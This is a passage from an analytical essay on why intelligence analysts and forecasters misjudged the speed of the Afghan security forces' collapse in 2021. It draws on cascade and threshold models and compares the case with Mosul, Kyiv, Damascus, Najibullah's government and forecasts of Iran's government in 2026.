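| 24 June | Sayed Karam, Ahmadabad | Garrisons withdrew after fighting; government forces soon retook both centres |
| 24 June | Rohani Baba | Police left without resisting |
| 1–2 July | Zurmat | Officials and soldiers left separately after a siege of nearly two months |

Mirzaka was a surprising place to start. Its people mostly supported the government, which kept a relatively large force there to guard the main road. In 2019 a local assembly had voted to keep the Taliban out and to punish anyone who let them in. The government's hold on Dzadzi Aryub had also seemed strong when Clark's colleagues interviewed soldiers and residents there for a report published in April.

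The Taliban had spent weeks preparing. They mined the main roads and announced an amnesty through mosque loudspeakers. They also went to soldiers' mothers and told them to call their sons home before the attack. Pro-Taliban social media accounts taunted the besieged men, writing that in a month "no one came to you".

Zurmat, the most populous district, held out longest. The army had a battalion of about 120 men there. On paper the district had 100 police, but local people counted no more than 30 and the district governor said he had 45. The governor refused to make a deal, but according to local elders, the battalion arranged its own withdrawal, which freed the Taliban to concentrate on the governor's compound. The governor and his men left on 1 July. The next day the soldiers drove away in police trucks, each with one light weapon, and Taliban fighters on motorbikes escorted them down a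 road that had been mined until the deal. Ruttig and Sadat could not get the army's account.

People in the region later asked why almost 1,000 government fighters had given way to 200 or 300 Taliban on motorbikes. Ruttig and Sadat think this underestimates the attackers, who brought in men from other provinces and from Pakistan. Even so, comparing troop numbers would have been a poor way to predict which side would win.

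The surrenders in Paktia came in quick succession, but dates alone cannot prove that one caused the next. The sieges overlapped. The siege of Dzadzi Aryub began about three weeks before Mirzaka fell, and the head of the provincial council said the border districts had been close to collapse for 20 days. Garrisons that run out of supplies in the same week will fall at about the same time, even if none hears about the others.

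Tsamkanai is harder to explain this way. A local analyst told Ruttig and Sadat that the Taliban put no military pressure on it or on two neighbouring districts, and that hundreds of men reportedly surrendered to very few Taliban fighters. The Taliban said they found large stocks of weapons, vehicles and ammunition there.

### The loyalties that no model included

Most quantitative comparisons counted every soldier on the government's payroll as loyal to it. But Antonio Giustozzi, a scholar of Afghanistan, told SIGAR that families sent one son into the army for the salary and might make another a mullah "just to hedge your bets". Carter Malkasian, a historian who had advised American commanders, said that many Afghans would fight bravely for their own villages but for little beyond them.

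District police chiefs linked these local loyalties to the state, but President Ghani kept replacing them. In mid-2020 his national security adviser replaced about 100 of the country's 364 district police commanders. By 2021 Ghani had replaced more than half of the district chiefs, almost all the army's corps commanders, and the ministers of defence and the interior. Many of the new police chiefs were soldiers in their mid-twenties with no ties to the places they were meant to defend, and one former deputy foreign minister said they immediately began making deals with the Taliban.

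The analyst Timor Sharan told SIGAR that the districts collapsed because of this reorganisation and "not because of the army". That is probably too strong, since some of the most critical witnesses were officials whom Ghani had dismissed or rivals he had tried to weaken, and districts with experienced defenders fell too. But tracking how long each police chief had served, and whether he came from the area, would have given analysts useful information missing from counts of troops and weapons.

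Local loyalties helped predict who would resist in June and July. In Paktia, the government kept three Dzadran tribal districts, where a militia once run by the CIA had recruited tribesmen hostile to the Haqqanis, a powerful Taliban family. In the eastern province of Nangarhar, soldiers and militias who had earlier fought the Islamic State beat back Taliban attacks. These loyalties were much less useful for predicting resistance in August, when Nangarhar's capital, Jalalabad, surrendered with barely a fight the night before Kabul fell.

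The Taliban knew more about these loyalties than Kabul or Washington did. With every telephone call and elder's visit, they tested whether a commander was willing to leave. A commander who was tempted could tell the elder so in private, but he had strong reason to tell his superiors that he would fight.

Afghan commanders had a long history of switching sides. In *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012), which compares the Afghan wars with others, notably the war in Bosnia, the political scientist Fotini Christia argued that leaders of armed groups choose their allies mainly by calculating power. They want to join a coalition that is strong enough to win, but small enough that they get a large share of the spoils and no partner can dominate the rest. They then justify the alliance by appealing to a shared religion, ethnicity or cause. Abdul Rashid Dostum, an Uzbek commander, fought for the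 communist government until 1992 and then helped to bring it down. He turned on his new allies in 1994 and rejoined them against the Taliban in 1996.

Christia's theory only partly fits the surrenders of 2021. It predicts that leaders who fear domination will unite against a group that is about to take everything. In the north, Dostum and two former rivals did agree to mount a joint resistance, but few men followed them. A resident of Dawlat Shah, in Laghman, told Sabawoon that commanders had ignored him when he needed work and that "we will never again fight for the interest of others". The Taliban had also attacked the north early, which *A Quarter of Afghanistan’s Districts Fall to the Taleban* (Clark and Ali, 2021) interprets as a pre-emptive strike to stop an opposition from organising there.

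Most garrison commanders were choosing between going home and possibly dying in a losing war, not bargaining for a share of power. The right choice depended heavily on what other commanders would do. Clark described district commanders deciding whether they wanted to be the last in their province still holding out.

### A hundred commanders

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, showed how decisions of this kind can produce a sudden collapse. Its example was a crowd deciding whether to riot, but the arithmetic applies equally to an army.

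In a simple example, 100 garrison commanders all hear about every surrender. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must surrender before he does. One commander has a threshold of 0, the next has 1, and so on up to 99. On the first day, the commander with a threshold of 0 surrenders. The commander with a threshold of 1 hears of it and surrenders too. That makes two surrenders, which is enough for the commander with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 have surrendered.

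If the commander whose threshold was 1 were slightly braver, or had slightly more ammunition, his threshold could be 2 instead. The first commander would still surrender, but nobody would follow him, because every other commander would need to see at least two surrenders before giving up.

| | First army | Second army |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 |
| Average threshold | 49.50 | 49.51 |
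| Commanders who surrender | 100 | 1 |

No realistic survey could detect a difference of 0.01 in the average. An analyst who measured average morale perfectly would still rate the two armies as equal, and would be badly wrong about one of them. Measuring strength instead of morale would not help, because the average would still not show the gap that stops the cascade.

The second army could hold for years with only one defection. But if the Taliban storm a post whose commander would have been among the last to surrender, the other commanders now count two losses. That is enough for both commanders with a threshold of 2 to surrender, which brings the total to four, and the rest follow. The army could therefore look stable for years even though losing one more outpost would make it collapse.

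Past stability was a weak guide in Afghanistan too. On 29 June the Long War Journal (2021) listed ten districts that had passed from government to Taliban control since 1 May without ever appearing as contested on its map. Andkhoi, in the north, had seen no fighting for 15 or 20 years and fell after two days. The Taliban never took Badakhshan when they ruled in the 1990s, but by mid-July 2021 they held nearly all of it. History was still of some use, because the ten districts made up only about one in eight of those the Taliban had gained since the spring, and most of the others had been contested first.

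Real commanders paid more attention to neighbours, relatives and former comrades than to a national count of surrenders, so a cascade could spread through one province and stop at the edge of the next. The Taliban's videos probably made it easier for surrenders to spread between provinces, because a soldier in Herat could watch a surrender in Laghman.

### Hidden preferences and public signals

Thresholds are hard to observe because people conceal them. The economist Timur Kuran made this point in *Now Out of Never* (1991), which asked why almost nobody had foreseen the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. Kuran distinguished between what people privately want and what they say in public. When dissent is dangerous, opponents of a government may applaud it, and each may then overestimate how much real support it has. A small event can bring a few opponents into the open, which makes it safer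 for the next group to join them. Afterwards people talk freely about their old discontent, which makes the revolution look inevitable.

Afghan officers had similar reasons to conceal their intentions. An officer who admitted that he might surrender risked arrest, so a public promise to fight was weak evidence that he would. In April, Afghan generals said that their troops were ready to "crush the Taliban". On 27 June, hundreds of men marched through Gardez, the capital of Paktia, with flags and guns and pledged to resist. On 14 August, elders and officials in Gardez were discussing whether to surrender the city. The march does not prove that the men were hiding anything, because some may have meant their pledge and changed their minds as the rest of the country fell.

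A public announcement can bring hidden doubts to a head because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. Suppose that a commander values holding his post at 1 if enough other garrisons stand with him, standing alone at −3, because he will probably die, and surrendering at 0. If he sees a probability *p* that enough others will stand, he should fight when:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 > 0, so p > 75%

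If all the commanders put *p* at 80%, they all fight. If an announcement lowers it to 70%, they all surrender, even though their weapons and their opinion of the Taliban have not changed. A private rumour has less effect, because the commander who hears it can hope that the others have not. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) that people who need to act together give public news more weight than its accuracy alone would justify, because it also helps them predict what others will do.

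Biden's withdrawal announcement on 14 April was a signal of this kind, but most of the surrenders came two months later, probably in part because many senior Afghans did not believe the announcement. Ghani's circle thought it was meant to put pressure on him. The US departure from Bagram and the fall of the first provincial capitals were harder to dismiss.

The clearest response came when Ghani himself fled. A squadron commander told SIGAR that he reached Kabul on 14 August with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots, ready to defend the city. Once the president left on 15 August, everyone who could fly an aircraft went to Tajikistan or Uzbekistan, although the helicopters worked as well as they had that morning. There was a precedent in 1992. President Najibullah's government had lasted three years after the Soviet withdrawal, but it fell within six weeks of his announcement in March that he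 would step down.

### Whether shortages were enough

The rival explanation, which does not rely on thresholds or hidden preferences, is that the ANDSF lost because it ran out of the means to fight. The United States had built an army that depended on aircraft, contractors and a complicated supply system, and then withdrew most of that support.

American airstrikes fell from about 620 a month in 2019 to roughly 85 a month after the Doha agreement. Aircraft carried out 1,631 strikes in 2020, almost half of them in the two months before the agreement. *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces* reports that the Afghan air force lost three-quarters of its maintenance contractors between April and June 2021, and that the share of its Black Hawk helicopters ready to fly fell from 77% to 39% in a single month, as demand for airstrikes soared. General Hibatullah Alizai, the last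 chief of the Afghan army, told SIGAR that contractors used to repair a damaged Black Hawk within 24 hours, but that after June it had to go to Dubai for weeks or months.

Many garrisons fell as one would expect from this explanation. In Shirin Tagab, in the north-west, soldiers fought for days until they ran out of ammunition, and the Taliban then captured several hundred men. The defenders of Malestan, in Ghazni province, warned that it would fall unless they received supplies, and it did. A deputy police chief in Kunduz said that his men were exhausted, that no reinforcements had come and that aircraft had not struck the Taliban in time. The Red Cross treated more than 4,000 wounded Afghans in the first ten days of August, so many that the army cannot simply have refused to fight.

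If shortages fully explain the collapse, the forecasting failure is also less excusable, because the contractors' departure was scheduled. In January 2021 the American unit advising the Afghan air force said that none of the Afghan aircraft were likely to remain effective for more than a few months after the contractors left. Anyone who took this literally would have expected the army to lose its main advantage by about autumn.

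Shortages do not easily explain why some places surrendered while they still had supplies. The battalion in Zurmat left ammunition behind. Mazar-i-Sharif, the largest city in the north and a historic centre of resistance to the Taliban, surrendered with barely a fight on 14 August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Surprise, panic and fateful choices*. The army was certainly weaker in mid-August than in July, but its stocks cannot have fallen fast enough to explain the loss of almost every remaining city within a few days.

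Some interviewees offered a third explanation, that Kabul had ordered the army not to fight. A civil engineer in Faizabad, the capital of Badakhshan, said an order from the presidential palace to give up ground had demoralised the soldiers there. These reports are mostly hearsay, and nobody has produced such an order. A false rumour could have had the same effect, though, because soldiers who believe their own side has betrayed them have little reason to stay.

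The morale and supply explanations partly overlap, because supplies affect how many surrenders elsewhere a commander can withstand before he surrenders too. A commander with a month's food and a working radio can hold out after ten others surrender, but one without clean water may give up after the first. American aircraft also kept surrenders from spreading. When Kunduz fell in 2015, American forces helped retake it within weeks, and other cities did not fall.

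One surrender could also leave the next garrison in a weaker military position, regardless of its morale. After Dawlat Shah surrendered in May, about 11 outposts along another road in Laghman gave up, which left a large force of reinforcements surrounded in Alisheng district. Those men resisted for about a month and then left with the help of elders. In Zurmat, the governor said, Taliban fighters arrived with heavy weapons after eight other districts had fallen.

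For a forecaster, it matters more whether each loss made the next one more likely. Through May and much of June, a shortage shared across garrisons could explain most of the pattern of losses. By August it no longer could, because garrisons were surrendering in response to news from elsewhere. The cascade might not have happened if Afghan forces had kept their air support and maintenance, but shortages alone would probably have led to a slower defeat, with more sieges like the one in Kunduz.

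The dates that the Afghanistan Analysts Network collected could support a stricter test. If surrenders spread from district to district, a district whose neighbour had fallen in the previous few days should have been more likely to fall than one with similar supplies and history whose neighbours had not. Researchers would still struggle to rule out a Taliban plan to attack both districts in the same week.

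### Whether a cascade excuses the forecasters

A sceptic can object that this theory would excuse any failed forecast. If one commander in a hundred can make the difference between stability and collapse, a forecaster who missed the collapse can always blame a threshold that nobody could see.

The objection is right about the exact date. Even the Taliban, who had been telephoning the commanders, did not foresee it. Muhammad Nasir Haqqani, a Taliban commander, reached the edge of Kabul on the morning of 15 August and found no soldiers or police there. He later said, "We never thought we would take Kabul so quickly."

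But a forecaster who cannot see individual thresholds can still estimate the risk. Suppose that each of the 100 commanders is equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 99, independently of the others. The chance that all of them surrender is then:

101⁹⁹ ÷ 100¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7%

Now suppose that bad news lowers everyone's threshold by the same amount, with 0 as the minimum:

| Fall in every threshold | Average threshold | Chance that all 100 surrender |
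|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 3% |
| 5 | 44.7 | 53% |
| 10 | 40.1 | 92% |

A forecaster cannot tell from the average whether a particular army will collapse, but a modest change in the average can make a very unlikely collapse probable. The percentages come from a hypothetical army and would be different if, for example, some commanders would never surrender. Still, they suggest that forecasters should have reacted strongly to news that made every garrison a little less willing to fight, such as the withdrawal of air support.

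The possibility of a cascade also means that a median forecast can hide a high risk of immediate collapse. An analyst might see a 30% chance that the government will collapse within two months and think that, if it survives, it is equally likely to fall at any time in the following three years. The median forecast is then about a year. A colleague who assumes a constant risk and the same median would put the chance of collapse within two months at only 11%. An official who hears "about a year" from both will not know that one sees nearly three times as much risk in the first two months as the other.

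Under this theory, therefore, forecasters have a good defence for missing the date only if they gave a fast collapse a substantial probability. Those who said that Kabul would last at least 18 months had ruled out the kind of collapse that makes dates unpredictable.

Knowing about cascades was not enough to predict when the army would collapse. In mid-July Clark wrote that Afghanistan had often "flipped" when forces feared ending up on the losing side, but she added that it was "not at that point yet". She also admitted that in May she had overestimated the army's ability or desire to hold its ground. Schroden had expected the ANDSF to hold out around the cities until 2022 and then either fail or reach a new stalemate. Giving more weight to morale and the Taliban's psychological campaign, as he later recommended, would have improved his assessment of who was winning, but not his estimate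 of when the army would break.

Earlier warnings had the same weakness. In a 2015 memo for PONARS Eurasia, the political scientist Charles Sullivan noted that Kabul had fallen in 1992, 1996 and 2001, and warned that it "might well fall again soon". Kabul did not fall for almost six more years, longer than a planner could have kept an evacuation force waiting.

A better approach is to decide in advance which events would show that a cascade had started. One possible warning sign was the loss of three provincial capitals within a week, which had not happened since the Taliban's defeat in 2001 and so would have produced no false alarms. Although this rule is easy to choose in hindsight, the intelligence agencies had already warned that the loss of cities could set off a rapid collapse. Zaranj fell on 6 August, Sheberghan on 7 August and three more capitals on 8 August. The rule would therefore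 have been met on 8 August, the day senior American officials unanimously advised against starting an evacuation.

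## The same forecasting problem in Iraq, Ukraine and Syria

It is impossible to tell from a single collapse which of its causes would operate elsewhere. Inflated payrolls and pressure to report progress arose partly from the American war in Afghanistan. If forecasters made similar mistakes about armies that the United States had not built, those two causes cannot be the whole explanation. The table compares Kabul in 2021 with four other cases, including President Najibullah's earlier, Soviet-backed Afghan government.

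| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Error about the defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul, 1988 | Government "will not long survive" the Soviet withdrawal | Fell 38 months after the withdrawal | Underestimated by about three years |
| Mosul, 2014 | No public date, but the head of American intelligence did not foresee a collapse | Iraqi forces in the north collapsed in June | Overestimated, by an unknown amount |
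| Kabul, 2021 | Taliban takeover at least 18 months away (27 April) | Fell after 110 days | Overestimated by at least 14 months |
| Kyiv, 2022 | Russia overruns Ukraine in a few weeks | Ukraine still fighting three years later | Underestimated by years |
| Damascus, 2024 | President Assad loses power "probably by next weekend" | Fell within eight hours | Overestimated by up to a week |

### The Afghan government that outlived the Soviet withdrawal

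Soviet troops finished leaving Afghanistan on 15 February 1989. Almost two years earlier, a CIA memo, *Regime Durability Under Various Withdrawal Timetables* (1987), had considered withdrawals lasting six, twelve and eighteen months. In all three cases, the analysts expected the communist government to fall before the last Soviet soldier left. They thought the announcement alone would start to break up the army. On the shortest timetable, they expected officials to look for ways to escape, tribal militias to rush to make peace with the rebels, and the armed forces to disintegrate. The government outlasted the Soviet withdrawal, but the forecast fairly describes the collapse of the Afghan state in August 2021.

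The memo assumed that Moscow would leave few advisers or aircraft behind and that Pakistan would stop supporting the rebels. But the American agencies' joint estimate of March 1988, the CIA's *USSR: Withdrawal From Afghanistan* (1988), judged that Najibullah would soon fall "even with continued Soviet assistance" and called his odds of lasting for a protracted period "very small". Elsewhere the estimate defined "small" odds as "perhaps less than one in five", so "very small" presumably meant well under 20%. If it meant 10%, the Brier score is 0.81. The June 2021 estimate has about the same score, but for overestimating Kabul's chance of survival.

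Hardly anyone outside the agencies did better. A late-1988 document in the Reagan Library attributes the same view to "most observers".

Jonathan Schroden explained what they had missed in The Diplomat's *Will Afghanistan Collapse When the US Withdraws?* (2021). Najibullah bought support by putting 700,000 people, out of a workforce of 3 million, on the state payroll. By 1991 about 170,000 militiamen were fighting on his side. Moscow sent roughly $300 million a month in aid, including aircraft, fuel, ammunition and wages. The rebels had no common plan, and they lost thousands of men when they attacked the eastern city of Jalalabad. After that, the army's morale rose and more local commanders made deals with the government. Cascade theory allows for this, because a commander who sees others staying loyal has more reason to stay loyal too.

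By November 1989 the agencies had corrected themselves. Their new estimate, *Afghanistan: The War in Perspective* (1989), said that the government would probably last another 12 months, and that an end to Soviet aid would be "devastating". Both judgments proved right. Aid stopped after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and Najibullah fell the following April.

Schroden used this history in June 2021 to argue that people predicting a quick collapse were "likely to be wrong" again. He acknowledged that the Taliban were more cohesive than the earlier rebels and that Ghani had less firm foreign backing than Najibullah. But Ghani held every major city, the Taliban had no aircraft or tanks, and American money seemed assured until 2024. Schroden also cited a security force of about 308,000 and a 2019 poll in which 65% of Afghans were satisfied with the government, though both figures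 turned out to be poor indicators of whether soldiers would fight. He concluded that the Taliban probably could not seize and hold more than a few provincial capitals.

The Soviet precedent gives two very different forecasts, depending on whether the American withdrawal is compared to the departure of Soviet troops or the end of Soviet aid. Najibullah survived for 38 months after the troops left but only about four months after the aid stopped. The United States was still sending money in 2021, so the troop withdrawal looked like the right comparison. But it was also removing the contractors who kept Afghan aircraft flying, which made the end of aid a better comparison than it seemed. Three-quarters of the air force's maintenance contractors had gone by the end of June, and counting four months from then would have put the collapse at the end of October 2021. That forecast would have been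 11 weeks too late, compared with more than three years for one based on the troop withdrawal.

Schroden correctly wrote that the most important indicator would be whether the political elites aligned with Ghani stayed with him. But by the time their choices became visible, very little time was left.

### Mosul, Kyiv and Damascus

The jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, in June 2014, although the United States had spent years training and equipping the Iraqi army. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, said afterwards that analysts had reported the army's "deficiencies" but had not predicted its will to fight. "I didn't see the collapse of the Iraqi security force in the north coming," he said, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Intelligence chief outlines challenges*. He said the agencies had made the same mistake in Vietnam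 and called will to fight "an imponderable".

Frederick Kagan, a military historian, told PBS that the signs had been visible. Analysts at a private institute had tracked many desertions in 2013, he said, and a large amnesty by the Iraqi prime minister that year also pointed to poor morale. He may be right, but such signs are hard to use, because the ANDSF had heavy desertion for years before it collapsed. Unlike the Afghan collapse, the one in Iraq stopped short of the capital, and the government in Baghdad survived.

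In February 2022, six months after the fall of Kabul, American intelligence agencies expected Russia to overrun Ukraine within weeks. Russian troops gave up their advance on Kyiv after about five weeks. General Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March that the Ukrainians had not seemed as ready as he thought they should be. "Therefore, I questioned their will to fight," he said, in testimony reported by TribLive. "That was a bad assessment on my part."

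Berrier did not say that analysts had underrated Ukraine to correct for having overrated Afghanistan. The agencies had also misjudged the attackers. Senators complained that the agencies had overrated Russian morale, training, doctrine and sergeants, according to the South China Morning Post, and Berrier agreed that overestimating Russia "was an issue". Kyiv may have survived because the defenders were determined, because the attackers were incompetent, or both, so its survival is not a reliable measure of Ukrainian resolve.

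Syria's government fell even faster than Afghanistan's. Rebels began an offensive west of Aleppo on 27 November 2024, and President Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December. *How the world got Syria wrong* (Lister, 2024) described these events as a surprise to everyone. On the afternoon of 7 December, an American official told CNN that Assad would "probably" have lost all power by the next weekend. He lost it less than eight hours later (DePetris, *America is not prepared for Syria after Assad*).

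That forecast was literally correct, since eight hours falls within a week, but it resembles the last estimate for Kabul. Assad's government lasted about 5% of the forecast period, and Ghani's lasted 4% of the 90 days that military analysts gave Kabul. In both cases the analysts could see a collapse under way and still allowed it far too much time.

A senior official also gave a familiar defence of the forecasters. He told reporters that every analyst he had spoken to thought the Syrian government "very brittle", and that he would not use the word "surprised", according to the Washington Examiner's *Warning signs were there that Assad’s grip in Syria was faltering*. Preparations began after Aleppo fell. The offensive took 12 days, so a warning triggered by the fall of several cities, like the one proposed for Afghanistan in the previous section, would have given Washington at most a few days'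 notice.

Nobody outside government yet knows how large the earlier error was. *Why Assad's fall took the world by surprise*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, says that what the agencies knew before the offensive "will come out over time".

### Why optimism cannot be the whole cause

If wishful thinking caused these errors, American analysts should have overrated the side that Washington favoured. If they instead relied too heavily on troops and weapons, which are easier to count than morale, they should have overrated whichever side looked stronger by those measures.

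| Case | Error about the defenders | Fits wishful thinking? | Fits counting troops and weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul, 1988 | Underestimated | Yes | No |
| Mosul, 2014 | Overestimated | Yes | Yes |
| Kabul, 2021 | Overestimated | Yes | Yes |
| Kyiv, 2022 | Underestimated | No | Yes |
| Damascus, 2024 | Overestimated | No | Yes |

Wishful thinking could explain three of the five cases, about as many as would be expected by chance. It doesn't explain the errors about Ukraine, which Washington supported, or Assad, whom it opposed. It may still have made the error about Kabul larger, since the pressure to report success that witnesses described was real. But less optimism among an agency's staff would not have improved its forecast for Kyiv, and would probably have made it worse.

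Relying too heavily on counts of troops and weapons fits the forecasting errors in four cases, but not those about Najibullah's government in Afghanistan. By 1989 his forces numbered about 342,000, against perhaps 85,000 rebel fighters. Analysts in 1987 and 1988 gave more weight to factionalism, desertion and low morale than to that advantage, and they were wrong because they overestimated how much these problems would matter. Their error suggests that paying more attention to morale is not enough to fix such forecasts.

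The likeliest common cause is that will to fight has a large effect on the outcome and that nobody measures it well. An invented example shows why this produces errors in both directions. Two armies have 100,000 soldiers each. In one, 20% will fight when it counts, and in the other 95% will. An analyst who cannot tell them apart assumes 60% for both:

| | Analyst expects | Soldiers who fight | Error |
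|---|---|---|---|
| First army | 60,000 | 20,000 | Three times too high |
| Second army | 60,000 | 95,000 | About a third too low |

The true average is 57.5%, so the analyst is almost unbiased but badly wrong about both armies. More pessimism would improve the first estimate and worsen the second.

Foreign support is a serious rival explanation for who won. Ghani was losing American air support and Assad's allies did not come to his aid, while Najibullah stayed in power for as long as Soviet supplies lasted. But forecasters knew about most of these changes, so the changes alone cannot explain why the forecasts were wrong. Forecasters misjudged how soldiers would respond, which may itself depend on whether soldiers expect help.

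### The Senate's request and the agencies' review

CNN reported in *US Intelligence community launches review following Ukraine and Afghanistan intel failings* that the Senate Intelligence Committee sent a classified letter to the Director of National Intelligence's office, the Pentagon and the CIA in May 2022. The committee pointed out that the agencies had underestimated how long Ukraine's army would hold out and overestimated how long the Afghans would.

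U.S. intelligence agencies had already begun a review. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, told lawmakers that the National Intelligence Council would examine how they judge "will to fight" and "capacity to fight", and that the agencies were looking at different methods for doing so. By June 2022 officials had identified some errors but had announced no timetable, according to DT Next's *American spy agencies review their misses on Ukraine, Russia*.

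Separating will from capacity is sensible because they require different evidence. An inspector can check whether a battalion has ammunition, but one with ammunition may still surrender, as the battalion in Zurmat did. However, will and capacity overlap, as they did in Afghanistan.

Four years after the review began, Bills (2026) acknowledged that "will to fight" still had no universally accepted definition and borrowed one from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the military.

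### RAND's model of will to fight

The US Army asked RAND for a way to assess the will to fight of partner nations' forces, according to Hodges, Connable and colleagues. The ANDSF was one such force. In 2018, three years before Kabul fell, RAND published two models, one for military units and one for national governments deciding whether to continue a war.

The unit model treats will to fight as both a disposition and a decision. This distinction is useful for Afghanistan because a soldier may be about as disposed to fight in August as he was in June, yet decide not to because the neighbouring garrison has surrendered. A survey of morale would mostly measure the disposition.

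The national model has 15 variables, and McNerney, Connable and colleagues call it exploratory in *National Will to Fight* and intend analysts to adapt it to each conflict. Their co-author Jasen Castillo developed the theory of cohesion that Schroden later applied to the ANDSF. *Structuring Cultural Analyses* describes both models as structured analytic tools. They give analysts a list of things to examine and a consistent way to record their judgments, but they do not convert those judgments into the probability that an army will collapse by a given date.

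RAND tested the unit model in simulated battles. In *Will to Fight*, Connable, McNerney and colleagues (2018) found that most military war games and simulations left out will to fight or included only minor stand-ins for it. When they added it to a simulation, the results of the fighting always changed, sometimes significantly.

This is good evidence that leaving will to fight out of a war game is a mistake, but not that the model predicts real battles. Any factor that makes simulated soldiers run away will change who wins, even if the analyst has set it at the wrong level. In the invented example above, raising the assumed 60% to 95% for both armies would change the predicted outcomes a great deal and make the forecast for the first army much worse.

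A proper test would have analysts rate several armies before they fight, record the ratings, and later compare them with what happened. It would also need a forecast based only on troops, weapons and supplies, to show whether the ratings improved on it. Separate teams would have to rate the same army independently, because a model is unreliable if teams using it reach different ratings.

In *The Will to Fight and the Fate of Nations* (2018), Connable and McNerney, who created the model, warned of "a dangerous misalignment" between American theories of war, which put human will at the centre, and how the American military operated. The 2021 collapse supports their view that will to fight matters. It is less clear that their method would have given a better date, since Schroden did not get one from Castillo's theory.

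### Forecasts of the Iranian government's survival

People published forecasts about the war with Iran before they knew its result. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, and President Donald Trump said the war would open the way for Iranians to rise up. Al-Monitor's *Iran war leaves Islamic republic intact and opponents divided* (2026) reported that months of fighting failed to dislodge the leadership. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei died on the first day of the attack, and by December his successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, was consolidating power, according to Azizi's *Tehran Games* (2026).

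Polymarket, a betting website, offers the closest thing to a scored forecast of the Iranian government's survival. Its users trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price is a rough probability of that event. On 28 February, prices implied a 59% chance that the government would survive the war, apparently meaning until the end of June, and a 55% chance that it would collapse by the end of 2027. By 8 June, the chance of survival was 99% and the chance of collapse was 13%, according to Arab News' *How long can Iran's regime fight on?* (2026).

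The forecasting website Good Judgment Open had questions about individual leaders. On 21 February, a week before the war, its crowd gave a 56% chance that President Masoud Pezeshkian would flee Iran or leave office before 6 June (*Before 6 June 2026, will Masoud Pezeshkian either flee Iran*, 2026). He was still president in July, when mourners heckled him beside Khamenei's coffin (Salem, 2026, *Iran’s hardliners warn of a ‘coup’ as US truce comes under pressure*). The crowd gave a 45% chance on a matching question about Khamenei (*Before 6 June 2026, will Ali Khamenei either flee Iran*, 2026).

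| Event | Date of forecast | Probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government falls by the end of June (Polymarket) | 28 February | 41% | No | 0.17 |
| Pezeshkian flees or leaves office (Good Judgment Open) | 21 February | 56% | No | 0.31 |
| Khamenei flees or ceases to be leader (Good Judgment Open) | 21 February | 45% | Yes | 0.31 |

Only the Polymarket score measures how well forecasters predicted state collapse. A question about a leader is a poor substitute, because a state can survive its leader's death, as Iran's did when Khamenei died. But the Polymarket score depends on a single price from a day when the news was changing by the hour.

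Traders betting on Iran evidently expected any collapse to come quickly. If the risk had been constant, a 55% chance of collapse by the end of 2027 would imply about a 14% chance by the end of June 2026, but the market's figure was 41%. The forecasters of 2021 had mostly assumed the opposite about Kabul, so the traders had either learned from that case or reacted to the bombing. In either case, they overestimated the near-term risk.

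The crowd on Good Judgment Open also erred in both directions. It rated Pezeshkian's departure as more likely than not, and he stayed. In 2021, on a question about Ghani that had almost the same wording and was open for about as long, it gave his departure an average chance of 34% or less, and he fled within a month.

The intelligence agencies seem to have done well. About a week before the war, the National Intelligence Council finished a classified assessment that even a large-scale assault was unlikely to oust Iran's government, according to the Daily Herald's *Intel report warns large-scale war ‘unlikely’ to oust Iran’s regime*. Fortune (2026) added that the council expected the government to survive even if the attackers killed its current leaders, as they later did. The people who leaked the assessment gave no probability, so it can't be scored, but it specifically addressed the killing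 of the leaders and has been right so far.

### Surprises and forgotten successes

The council's assessment of Iran became public because it contradicted the president in the middle of a war. Most correct forecasts that a government will survive attract no attention. When the 2022 review was announced, the Dupuy Institute's *Intelligence Failures* (2022) suggested that the agencies extend it to earlier mistakes, including those about the fall of the Soviet Union, the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's missing weapons and the Bay of Pigs. A list of mistakes leaves out the governments that analysts correctly expected to survive.

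The comparison cases have the same flaw. Sorting them by forecast and outcome makes it visible:

| | It fell | It held |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecasters expected it to hold** | Mosul, Kabul in 2021, Damascus | Iran in 2026, and many forgotten cases |
| **Forecasters expected it to fall** | Najibullah, once Soviet aid stopped | Najibullah in 1989, Kyiv |

All five cases in this section's first table come from the top left and bottom right of this table. One example of each is enough to establish that errors run in both directions, but we can't use these cases to estimate how often forecasters are wrong.

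That frequency determines what forecasters should do differently. Suppose they had given each of the five surprises a 10% chance, and a critic says they should have said 30%. Over many forecasts, 30% gets the better Brier score only if such surprises happen more than 20% of the time. The five surprises would therefore support the critic only if they came from fewer than 25 comparable forecasts, and nobody has published a list of those forecasts.

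Choosing cases by their outcome also makes warning signs look more reliable than they are. Desertion preceded the collapses in Mosul and Kabul, but Najibullah's army also suffered from desertion and held on for three years. To find out whether desertion predicts collapse, a researcher would have to start with every army with a high desertion rate and count how many collapsed.

The choice of a base rate can also go wrong in this way. In the summer of 2025 a forecaster at Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, estimated how often governments fall in Iran's neighbourhood. He listed Afghanistan, Syria, Iraq and, as a partial case, Lebanon over 25 years, and arrived at 2% to 4% a year. Four falls in 25 years is a rate of 4% a year if the neighbourhood contains four countries and 2% if it contains eight. The estimate therefore depends on counting the countries whose governments did not fall,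 which are easier to overlook.

The agencies' review was open to the same criticism. It used Ukraine and Afghanistan as its cases, according to KTVZ, and both were forecasting failures. Reviewers can learn what analysts overlooked by studying failures, but they also need to study successes to find out whether analysts overlooked the same things when they were right.

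## Tests of AI forecasters and what they show about state collapse

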